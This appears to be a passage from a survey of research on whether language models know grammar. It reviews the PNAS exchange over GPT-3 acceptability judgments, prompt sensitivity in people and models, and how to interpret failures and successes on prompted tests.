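Researchers also compare a model's answers with people's judgments of the same sentences. One such comparison led to a dispute in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2023 and 2024. Two groups tested the same GPT-3 models on overlapping sets of sentences and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they measured different things.

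### The dispute in PNAS

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested language models and people on 80 English sentences, half of them grammatical. The sentences covered eight phenomena, including the order of adverbs, agreement attractors and center embedding, in which one relative clause sits inside another. The researchers asked two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times per sentence. Eighty people answered the same question, each judging the ten sentences for one phenomenon, also ten times per sentence.

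| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 0.64 | −1.30 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 0.45 | −0.69 |

The last two columns follow from the first two by the formulas of signal detection theory. All three models were biased towards answering "yes", davinci3 very strongly, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. People did well on both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

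The yes-bias explains only a small part of the low accuracy. With the same sensitivity (d') and a neutral threshold, the models would have scored only 59% to 63%. Pooling eight phenomena can make d' look lower than it is if a model's threshold differs between them, but the d' values here are close to zero, which means the models could barely distinguish the two kinds of sentence under this prompt.

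The models' consecutive answers about the same sentence also differed in an estimated 22% of cases. Dentella and colleagues used the default settings, which leave some randomness in the answers. If a model had an 88% chance of answering yes to a sentence, consecutive answers would differ 21% of the time (2 × 0.88 × 0.12). At a temperature of 0, the same model would almost always answer yes. But randomness doesn't explain the errors, because the share of yes answers rose from 75% to 85% when Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence.

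They anticipated the objection that the models had not understood the question. They replied that ChatGPT displays a warning when it can't carry out a request, and that none appeared. This reply is weak, because models often answer questions they can't handle. Their better argument is that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, nobody can ever refute the claim that models have human-like language abilities.

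Hu, Mahowald and three colleagues replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, a letter published in 2024. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. By this measure, davinci2 and davinci3 had accuracy at or near 100% on every phenomenon except center embedding, where human accuracy was 47.1%. The lower a sentence's surprisal (its negative log probability) relative to its partner's, the more often people had called it grammatical, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

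Researchers also questioned the reference labels. People accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" 43% of the time, although these are labeled ungrammatical. Some other test sentences use "themselves" for one person, as in "the foreman saved themselves". One group of participants rejected these sentences and another accepted them, which looks more like a difference between speakers than inattention.

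The letter's last argument is that people and models did different tasks. People pressed C for correct or N for not correct, while the models wrote free text that the researchers coded. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave the models the same C-or-N instruction as people. The yes-bias disappeared in every model except davinci2, but davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance. Losing the bias did not make davinci3 much more accurate, as its low d' would predict. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the team added to the test, scored higher than people by the original labels.

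Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that this holds humans and models to different standards, because people had judged sentences one at a time while the probability test compared two. They looked for the threshold of string probability that best separated the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best threshold classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, almost the same as the models' accuracy when asked for judgments. They also found that Hu et al. had counted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer of "C". Leivada and colleagues give no other example and don't say how many replies were coded this way, so it is unclear how much such coding affected the results.

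The threshold argument is the weaker part of this reply, because Hu and colleagues later showed that even a model with perfect grammar would have no such threshold. The close match between 60% and 59% is therefore probably a coincidence. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) extended their argument in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They reasoned that if probability tracks grammar, a model should assign lower probabilities to ungrammatical sentences than to sentences with other kinds of violation. They concluded from their results that probability is not a reliable proxy for grammar. This test has a similar weakness, because a strange meaning can lower a sentence's probability as much as a grammatical error can.

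The objection about different standards is harder to dismiss. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues both replaced questions with probabilities and replaced single sentences with pairs. People might also have done better if they had seen both sentences, but the exchange includes no data on human choices between the same pairs. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, call the broader problem the "human-like paradox": researchers call models human-like based on a method that nobody can use on humans, while rejecting one that linguists have used on humans for decades.

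Still, the two main results are compatible. Davinci2 and davinci3 assigned probabilities that reflected most of these grammatical contrasts, but could not reliably judge single sentences when asked.

### GPT-4 and later models

In September 2023, Dentella and colleagues put the same question to GPT-4, using the 40 sentences covering four phenomena that had been difficult for earlier models. GPT-4's accuracy was 80.3%, compared with 76.1% for people. It was 93.5% accurate on grammatical sentences, which implies 67.1% on ungrammatical ones. Its d' was about 1.96, at least three times that of any model in the 2023 experiment, and its c was −0.54, a moderate bias towards answering yes. The question had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the model, although the sentences were already public and GPT-4 may have seen them.

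Dentella and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is not sensitive to grammaticality in the way people are. It was less accurate than people on ungrammatical sentences, and its accuracy on them fell slightly with repetition while people's rose. It also changed its answer more often than people did (12.5% of cases against 9.6%). But when they compared only the answer given more often for each sentence, they found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-4 and people. Randomness under the default settings may explain the extra changes. *For GPT-4 as with Humans* (2025) set the temperature to 0 and asked for each rating ten times, and GPT-4's ratings of sentences with long-distance dependencies replicated the human pattern.

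Most people would also fail on some of the sentences that critics have used against models. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to rate seven such sentences from 1 (ungrammatical) to 7 (grammatical). They had GPT-4o rate newly written sentences of the same types, so that it could not rely on memorized answers, and then asked it for the ratings that professional linguists would give.

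| Sentence rated by people | Reference label | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, as linguists would rate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogs dogs dog dogs." | Grammatical | 2.08 | 2 | 7 |
| "Fish fishermen catch eat worms." | Grammatical | 2.19 | 3 | 7 |
| "The key to the drawers are on the table." | Ungrammatical | 4.71 | 2 | 2 |
| "The village of the fundamentally flawed ideas have not met the criteria." | Ungrammatical | 3.76 | 2 | 2 |
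| "More people have been to Russia than I have." | Ungrammatical | 4.85 | 5 | 6 |
| "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack." | Grammatical | 1.44 | 3 | 7 |
| "The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack." | Ungrammatical | 1.71 | 5 | 7 |

Goldberg and colleagues count six disagreements between people and the reference labels. They treat any rating above 3.5 as "grammatical", but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. Using 4 as the cut-off reduces the count to five. With either cut-off, a model that judged like the average participant would get most of these sentences wrong.

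When asked for linguists' ratings, GPT-4o came to agree with the labels on five of the seven sentences. Liu and Reiter found that giving a model the role of a linguist made little difference, but they used forced choices, and linguists and other people disagree on most of these seven sentences. Two of GPT-4o's ratings also moved further from the labels, rising from 5 to 6 for the type of sentence about Russia and from 5 to 7 for the type of the last sentence, which lacks a verb and which people also rated ungrammatical.

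In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, the published version of this work, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) report new ratings from GPT-4o. These correlated with people's ratings at 0.60 under a neutral prompt, and at 0.89 when the prompt assigned the role of a "usage-based" linguist, who studies grammar as something people learn from use. With only seven sentences, a correlation of 0.60 could easily be due to chance, and the neutral ratings in the table above have about zero correlation with the human ones. The usage-based result is stronger. When the prompt described an expert in generative syntax, who derives sentences from formal rules, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 each matched the labels on five of the seven sentences.

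### Changing the instructions for people

Human scores also depend on how researchers run the test. Rakshit and colleagues gave people short statements about who had kissed, avoided or yelled at whom, followed by a question. Participants who could reread the statements got 85.2% right, and those who saw the question only after the statements had disappeared got 73.0%. GPT-4 had scored 81%, according to Goldberg and colleagues, which is worse than the first group and better than the second. The newer models o1-mini and GPT-5 scored higher than people in both conditions.

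Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, made the same changes to the instructions for people and for models. They started with a basic prompt for each task and wrote about 40 variants. They expected some changes to have little effect on people, such as synonyms, typing errors and a different order of labels. They expected others to matter, such as new labels, added definitions or a request for an explanation. Five open-weight models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, answered each prompt 100 times for each text.

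For the human part of the experiment, the researchers chose two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Each task had ten prompts, including the basic one, and ten people judged each text under each prompt. Nobody saw more than one prompt for the same task.

To measure the effect of a change, Li and colleagues compared the distribution of answers under the new prompt, P, with the distribution under the basic prompt, Q. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

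JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and the sums run over the labels. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. The table shows some of the published distances, and those for the models are averaged over all five.

| Change to the prompt | Task | Models | People | Significant for people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
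| Synonyms for the labels | Emotion | 0.42 | 0.44 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Different number of labels | Offensiveness | 0.47 | 0.35 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Definitions of task and labels | Offensiveness | 0.27 | 0.33 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Labels in reverse order | Offensiveness | 0.27 | 0.32 | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Labels in random order | Emotion | 0.21 | 0.29 | No |
| Labels in capitals | Offensiveness | 0.25 | 0.30 | No |
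| Typing errors in the labels | Offensiveness | 0.23 | 0.29 | No |
| Typing errors in the labels | Emotion | 0.25 | 0.34 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Request to be careful | Emotion | 0.07 | 0.34 | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Different conjunction | Offensiveness | 0.06 | 0.31 | No |

The human distances are never close to zero, even for trivial changes, because two groups of ten people will give somewhat different answers by chance, even with identical instructions. Chance has much less effect on the model distances, which are based on 100 answers, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. We can still compare how much the distances vary from one change to another. Across all the changes tested on both, the standard deviation was 0.14 for models and 0.03 for people, so the distances depended much more on the particular change for models than for people.

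Renaming the labels affected both people and models. When Li and colleagues replaced the names of the emotions with synonyms, the human distance was 0.44, well above the usual 0.3. Capital letters and random label order affected the models but had no detectable effect on people. Reversing the order of the offensiveness labels affected some models more than others, producing a distance of 0.18 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.48 for Mixtral 8x7B.

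The weaker human effects may not be real. The paper's table of significance tests has 18 results, and about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The tests also treat the texts as independent, although each person judged 20 of them. Someone who finds everything offensive affects the results for all 20, which makes chance differences between groups look significant. These problems cast doubt on the effect of asking people to be careful, the one change that seemed to affect people but hardly any model. The effects of changing the labels are much more likely to be real.

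These tasks are closer to text classification than to linguistic annotation. Whether a text is offensive depends partly on the reader's values, whereas the choice between "noun" and "verb" depends mostly on grammar and the conventions of the tag set. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with more objective tasks. Their result on labels probably also applies to acceptability, since "grammatical", "acceptable" and "natural" also mean different things to people. Dentella and colleagues argue that human judgements of sentences stay consistent across task formats, though they also cite evidence that people judge contrasting sentences differently when they see them together rather than singly.

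An earlier experiment with survey questions also found that people and models react to different changes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions, and that the models generally did not reproduce human biases such as the tendency to agree. Further training on human feedback made the models less sensitive to wording changes that bias people and more sensitive to other changes.

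### Scoring against people who disagree

If people's answers move with the instructions, a model whose answers move in the same way is not defective. Accuracy against a single reference label can't show this. In an invented example, two instructions ask about a set of sentences with unusual adverb order, all labeled ungrammatical. The table shows how often people and two models accept them:

| Instruction | People | Model A | Model B |
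|---|---|---|---|
| Would you say this? | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Does this follow the rules of standard written English? | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Model A's accuracy is 55% under one instruction and 80% under the other, so it looks both inaccurate and sensitive to the prompt, while model B scores 100% under both. But model A accepts these sentences exactly as often as people do, and model B always rejects sentences that many speakers would use. Which model is better depends on whether the researcher wants it to apply the reference labels or to predict what speakers will accept.

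To compare a model with people, a researcher needs several human judgements per sentence for each version of the instructions. Li and colleagues found that models' answers generally resembled people's more closely when both received the same version. Comparing a model's answers to a new prompt with human answers to an old one can therefore understate how closely the model resembles people.

Researchers also have to decide whether to treat a model as one speaker or many. Li and colleagues compared a model's 100 answers with those of a group of annotators. Dentella and colleagues treated ten answers as coming from one speaker, who should be consistent. Suppose half of all speakers always accept "themselves" for one person and the other half always reject it. A model that produces "yes" half the time would match the group perfectly, but its answers would be inconsistent in a way that no individual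 speaker's are. At a temperature of 0, it would produce the same answer every time, as a single speaker would, but its answers would no longer reflect the disagreement among speakers.

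## What a prompted failure or success shows about knowledge

Researchers often infer from a model's performance on a prompted test whether it has learned the rule being tested. This inference is less reliable the more often models pass without knowing the rule or fail despite knowing it.

### How much a failure proves

The argument from failure is that a model with knowledge of the rule would pass, this model failed, and so it lacks the knowledge. The logic is valid, but the first premise is false for most prompts. A model can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule:

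| Reason for failing | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The model takes "better" to mean "clearer" | Ask about grammar explicitly |
| Unfamiliar term | The question uses "absolutive" | Describe the case in plain words |
| Response bias | The model answers yes to everything | Score grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately |
| Output format | The right answer is in a field that the scorer ignores | Read a sample of the raw replies |

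Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, reports a failure by GPT-4 that may have come from misreading the instruction. GPT-4 had to choose the better English sentence from a pair that, in simplified form, is "The woman that Mary met and that John talked about arrived" and "The woman that Mary met and that John talked about his idea arrived". The second is ungrammatical, because a gap in one of the joined clauses requires a gap in the other. GPT-4 chose it and described it as clearer and more informative, which would be a sensible answer to a question about style. The exchange by itself is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 hadn't learned the rule. However, a model's explanation may not reflect how it made its choice, and Katzir also cites an experiment in which four other models failed on this rule.

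Putting an easy contrast into the same prompt is a useful control. If the model passes, it can probably read the instruction, understand the terms and produce the format. Response bias is harder to exclude this way. Lampinen (2024) points out in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* that a constant bias can distort answers more on hard items, where the model has less evidence to outweigh it.

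An imperfect test still provides some evidence, and an invented example shows how much. Suppose a model that has learned the rule fails 30% of the prompts a researcher might write, and a model that hasn't learned it fails 90%. To fail a prompt is to score below a fixed pass mark on a whole set of sentences. The odds that the model lacks the knowledge change by the ratio of these rates:

odds after the failure = odds before × (0.9 / 0.3)

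One failure therefore favours ignorance by 3 to 1. A researcher who began with even odds should now think it 75% likely that the model lacks the knowledge. If earlier evidence had favoured knowledge by 4 to 1, the odds after the failure would still favour knowledge by 4 to 3.

Treating three failed paraphrases as 27-to-1 evidence (3 × 3 × 3) that a model lacks the knowledge assumes that, if the model does have it, failing one paraphrase doesn't make it more likely to fail the next. But a model that has the knowledge and doesn't understand the word "grammatical" will fail every paraphrase that contains it.

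Suppose 20% of models with the knowledge have a problem of this kind and fail all three paraphrases, while the rest fail each one independently 12.5% of the time. The overall failure rate for one paraphrase is still 30% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). But the chance of failing all three is about 20% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³), instead of the 2.7% expected if all failures were independent. A model without the knowledge fails all three 73% of the time if its failures are independent. Three failures are therefore only 3.6 times as likely from a model without the knowledge as from one with it, compared with 3 times for a single failure.

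A different kind of test, such as measuring string probabilities, would add more evidence. If models failed it at the same rates as the prompted test but for unrelated reasons, failing both would favour the conclusion that the model lacks the knowledge by 9 to 1.

### Right answers to the wrong question

With the same invented rates, a pass favours knowledge by 0.7 / 0.1, or 7 to 1, so it is better evidence than a failure. This depends on models without the knowledge rarely passing. If a shortcut lets them pass half the time, the ratio falls to 1.4 to 1.

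Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, showed that a model can answer a task correctly even when the prompt asks a different question. They tested models on entailment, which means deciding whether one text follows from another, and some of their prompts gave instructions for a different task. T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 78% when the prompt asked "Are we justified in saying" the second text, and the same 78% when it asked "Is that grammatically correct?" All the texts were grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar instruction would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

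T0++ also scored 72% when the only words between the two texts were a remark about how annoying inflections are. Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person doing that. They considered whether the models ignored their instructions, but most models did much worse without any, so the added words had some effect.

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) then gave the prompts to people. With the irrelevant remark about inflections, people scored 79% on entailment, though on items the researchers had chosen to be easy. Four models, including GPT-4, scored between 67% and 83%. Success with an irrelevant instruction is therefore not evidence that a model uses a process unlike a person's, because people also fall back on the most obvious task.

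People and models differed on misleading instructions. When asked whether the second text meant the same as the first, people answered that question and scored 0% on entailment. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100%, which means they judged entailment instead. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 was closer to people than the other models, but its results varied a lot between instructions.

Webson and colleagues could tell which task a participant was doing because they chose items on which the two tasks had opposite answers. For example, they paired a passage about rabbits with a false statement made from the same words, and asked whether the two had many words in common. The correct answer is yes, but a participant who judged entailment instead would answer no.

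Tests of grammar can use the same design. A model might judge whether a sentence is plausible when the prompt asks whether it is grammatical. "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is plausible but ungrammatical, and "The cabinet ate the keys" is grammatical but implausible. A model that judges plausibility will get both wrong. If all the grammatical sentences in a test are plausible and all the ungrammatical ones are implausible, the same model will score 100%.

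### The "so ... that" sentences

Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right*, tested sentences that look alike but differ in what causes what:

- In "It was so big that it fell over", the size caused the fall. The same pattern occurs in "I was so happy that I cried".
- In "I was so happy that I was freed", the event after "that" caused the feeling.
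- In "I was so certain that I saw you", neither part caused the other.

In the main test, the researchers removed "so" from sentences from Wikipedia and Amazon reviews, then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 whether the shorter sentence followed from the original. "I was so happy that I was freed" implies "I was happy that I was freed". But "I was so happy that I cried" doesn't imply "I was happy that I cried", because the shorter sentence means that the crying was the reason for the happiness.

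Accuracy was about 90% when the conclusion followed and below 10% when it didn't. If the test had contained only sentences like "I was so happy that I was freed", the 90% would have looked like knowledge of the construction. The results on the other sentences show that the models answered "it follows" to nearly everything.

Zhou and colleagues then asked directly about the direction of causation. In this table, "result" sentences are like "so happy that I cried", and "feeling" sentences are like "so happy that I was freed". The last column shows the average of the two accuracies.

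| Question | Model | Result | Feeling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the main clause cause the "that" clause? | GPT-4 | 84.0% | 8.9% | 46.4% |
| | Llama 2 | 93.7% | 47.0% | 70.3% |
| Did the "that" clause cause the main clause? | GPT-4 | 40.2% | 48.0% | 44.1% |
| | Llama 2 | 71.2% | 81.9% | 76.5% |
| Which of the two caused the other? | GPT-4 | 54.8% | 79.3% | 67.0% |
| | Llama 2 | 45.5% | 78.3% | 61.9% |

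The format of the question determines which model looks better. Llama 2 does far better than GPT-4 when each direction has its own question, but GPT-4 does better when the model has to choose between the directions.

Even the reading that GPT-4 favours changes with the prompt. It did much better on result sentences when asked the first question, but much better on feeling sentences when given the choice. However, the prompt for the choice always listed the feeling reading first, so a preference for the first option could explain part of the change. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have some representation of the direction of cause, though far from a perfect one. The table supports this for Llama 2, which scored above 50% under all three questions, more than a constant answer would get.

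*Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* (Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that used no questions. The researchers hid the word "so" and measured the probability assigned to it by RoBERTa, a weaker model from 2019 that learned to fill gaps in text. A result sentence needs "so", whereas the other two types also allow words such as "very". The researchers counted a sentence as the result type when the probability of "so" exceeded 0.78, which classified 272 of 277 sentences correctly.

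Rozner and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing the results, but almost any value between 0.6 and 0.9 worked nearly as well. They also corrected or set aside six of the 11 sentences the method had apparently got wrong. One was "This was so funny that I had to buy another copy", which was originally labelled a feeling sentence. Without these changes, accuracy would be about 96%, still well above the 68% to 87% that Zhou and colleagues got with trained probes on larger models.

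RoBERTa's success makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had failed to learn the pattern, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 understood the sentences. A model can learn where "so" is obligatory without learning what causes what. Rozner and colleagues partly tested this with 31 sentences like "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom". In every one, "so" had its strongest statistical link to the "that" that introduces the result. But this link between words doesn't show that the model understood the causes, which Zhou and colleagues had asked about.

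### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence and performance, which Hu and Levy apply to models, comes from Noam Chomsky's work on human speakers. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip, whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence of Mandarin doesn't know the language.

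Firestone argues that researchers should compare people and machines only after allowing for obstacles that affect one but not the other, as psychologists do with infants and animals. Babies drop toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They may therefore drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

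Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence for a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may not have the right vocal tract for English, so researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to one called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the syntax, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Lampinen applied this reasoning to grammar. Earlier research had found that people handled nested sentences more reliably than models did. In the hardest type, such as "The actors that the singer near the windows praises are famous", the model has to prefer "praises" to "praise" although two of the three nouns before the verb are plural. The people had 40 practice trials and feedback after each answer, while the models received only the beginning of each test sentence.

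Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did worse than chance on two difficult types under those conditions. When Lampinen put two simpler grammatical sentences in front of each item, it made fewer errors than people on every type. With eight, its error rate was below 10% on every type. Examples without nesting also brought its error rate well below that of people on the hardest type, so they can't have taught it nesting. Lampinen suggests that they mainly indicated that grammatical text would follow.

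He also reanalysed the human data and found that people were not clearly better than chance the first time they saw the hardest types after training. The comparison with the model isn't exact, because the people looked for errors in Italian, while the model chose between English verb forms.

To illustrate his view that a model's failures are failures of competence, Katzir uses the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". People can often work out such sentences if they have more time. When GPT-3.5 couldn't say what the mouse did, Katzir told it to think longer, and it failed again.

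That exchange is a poor test of extra time, because GPT-3.5 can do more computation only by producing more text before it answers, and it went straight to its answer. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation without writing anything. In one example, a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars, the task was to identify what was too big for the jars. After a few repetitions the model ranked "jars" higher, and after more it ranked "glow sticks" higher, which was correct. Its parameters were the same throughout, so the first answer reflected a limit on computation. Katzir's general claim that more resources don't help a model is therefore false, though some failures will persist however long a model runs.

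If a model's linguistic competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings, as Hu and Levy propose, then failing a prompted test doesn't settle whether the model lacks the knowledge when those probabilities are right. Katzir objects that probability is not the same as grammaticality, but this objection matters less when the test compares well-matched minimal pairs.

Instruction tuning is another problem for the proposal that a model's competence is in its string probabilities. Hu and Levy tested some tuned models but no chat models, because OpenAI did not provide their probabilities. In White and Arase's later experiment, the tuned Gemma 4 31B did far better by its Yes/No score than by string probability. If the proposal were right, the model would be performing far better than its competence allows. A defender could use the base version's probabilities instead, but the base version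 is a different model.

Lampinen's experiment raises a similar difficulty for base models. He compared the probabilities Chinchilla gave to two verb forms, without asking it any questions. In the hardest sentences, Chinchilla favored the wrong form until other sentences were placed before them. Testing sentences in isolation had understated what the model had learned, as it did in Ide and colleagues' experiments with templates.

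Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard under fair conditions, meaning conditions in which nothing unrelated to that capacity gets in the way. This definition does not depend on one kind of measurement. They count interference inside the model as an obstacle, along with awkward tasks and too little computation. For example, small networks trained on a form of addition can learn a general method and still give wrong answers because answers they memorised earlier interfere with it.

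Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers can isolate the general method inside the network and show that it works, which is their reply to the objection that such an easily disrupted method shows only fragile competence. Their reply is convincing for addition in a small network, but isolating and testing a grammatical rule in a large language model is much harder.

Their definition also lets researchers excuse any failure by calling the test unfair. Lampinen mentions the old criticism that this makes claims about competence unfalsifiable. Researchers can reduce the problem by stating beforehand which change should help and by how much. If they think the word "grammatical" is the obstacle, replacing it should improve the score. If it doesn't, they should give up that explanation, as researchers stopped blaming the vocal tract for chimpanzees' failure to learn language.

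### Using, answering, and answering under any wording

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that a model uses a rule when it produces or predicts text, that it can state the rule or apply it to a sentence when asked, and that it can do so under any reasonable wording of the question.

A model can use a rule without being able to answer questions about it, as White and Arase's small base Gemma did. It can also answer such questions from something it has read, which would fit the weak link that Song, Hu and Mahowald found between answers and probabilities. In the PNAS exchange, one side tested whether GPT-3 models used the rules, and the other tested whether they could answer questions about them.

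A model can also state a rule without being able to apply it, or apply it without being able to state it. For example, it might explain correctly that a verb agrees with its subject and then accept "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" as grammatical, so a study needs to test both abilities.

Some people would say that a model doesn't know a fact if it answers a question about it correctly but fails when the question is paraphrased. They would argue that both versions have the same answer, so anyone who knows it and understands both questions will get both right, and a model that gets only one right must have been responding to the particular words.

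A model may fail one of the paraphrases because it misunderstood the question, so this argument supports the conclusion that the model lacks the information only if the researcher can rule out misunderstanding. People, too, can misunderstand a question about grammar and still know the grammar. Lampinen's results show how much a model's success can depend on cues about the task.

Still, the reply doesn't apply to every model that succeeds occasionally. In the invented example, a model without the knowledge passes 10% of prompts, so it would pass about two out of 20. A model that fails only two out of 20 probably has the knowledge but has trouble with those two prompts. Neither model can answer under every reasonable wording.

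### What a study has to report

| Claim | Evidence to report |
|---|---|
| The model uses the rule | Its preferences between minimal pairs without a question; whether the preference reverses when "key" replaces "keys"; whether the model is base or tuned; any text placed before the sentences |
| It can state or apply the rule when asked | The full prompt and settings; the rule as the model states it; accuracy on new sentences, separately for each correct answer and each order of the options; the share of unusable replies; items on which a likely misreading gives the opposite answer |
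| It can do so under any reasonable wording | How the researchers chose the wordings, and when; the result for each wording; the share of items it gets right under all of them |
| It lacks the rule | Its results on easy items with the same prompts; failures under methods with different weaknesses; its results after examples or more room to reason |

Nobody can test every reasonable wording. A model that passes under all of 20 randomly drawn wordings could still fail under as many as 14% of the others, since a model with that failure rate would pass all 20 about 5% of the time. A study should report this limit with the result. Researchers can decide which wordings are reasonable by giving them to people, as Webson and colleagues did, and leaving out those that people misread.

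To claim that models do worse than people, researchers also need human results on the same task, with comparable instructions and practice. Lampinen recommends giving models examples if people had them, choosing them as carefully as the people's, and trying several sets. The examples shouldn't give away the answers. His examples shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test sentences, had roughly equal numbers of singular and plural nouns, and left out the hardest type of sentence, which the people had practised.
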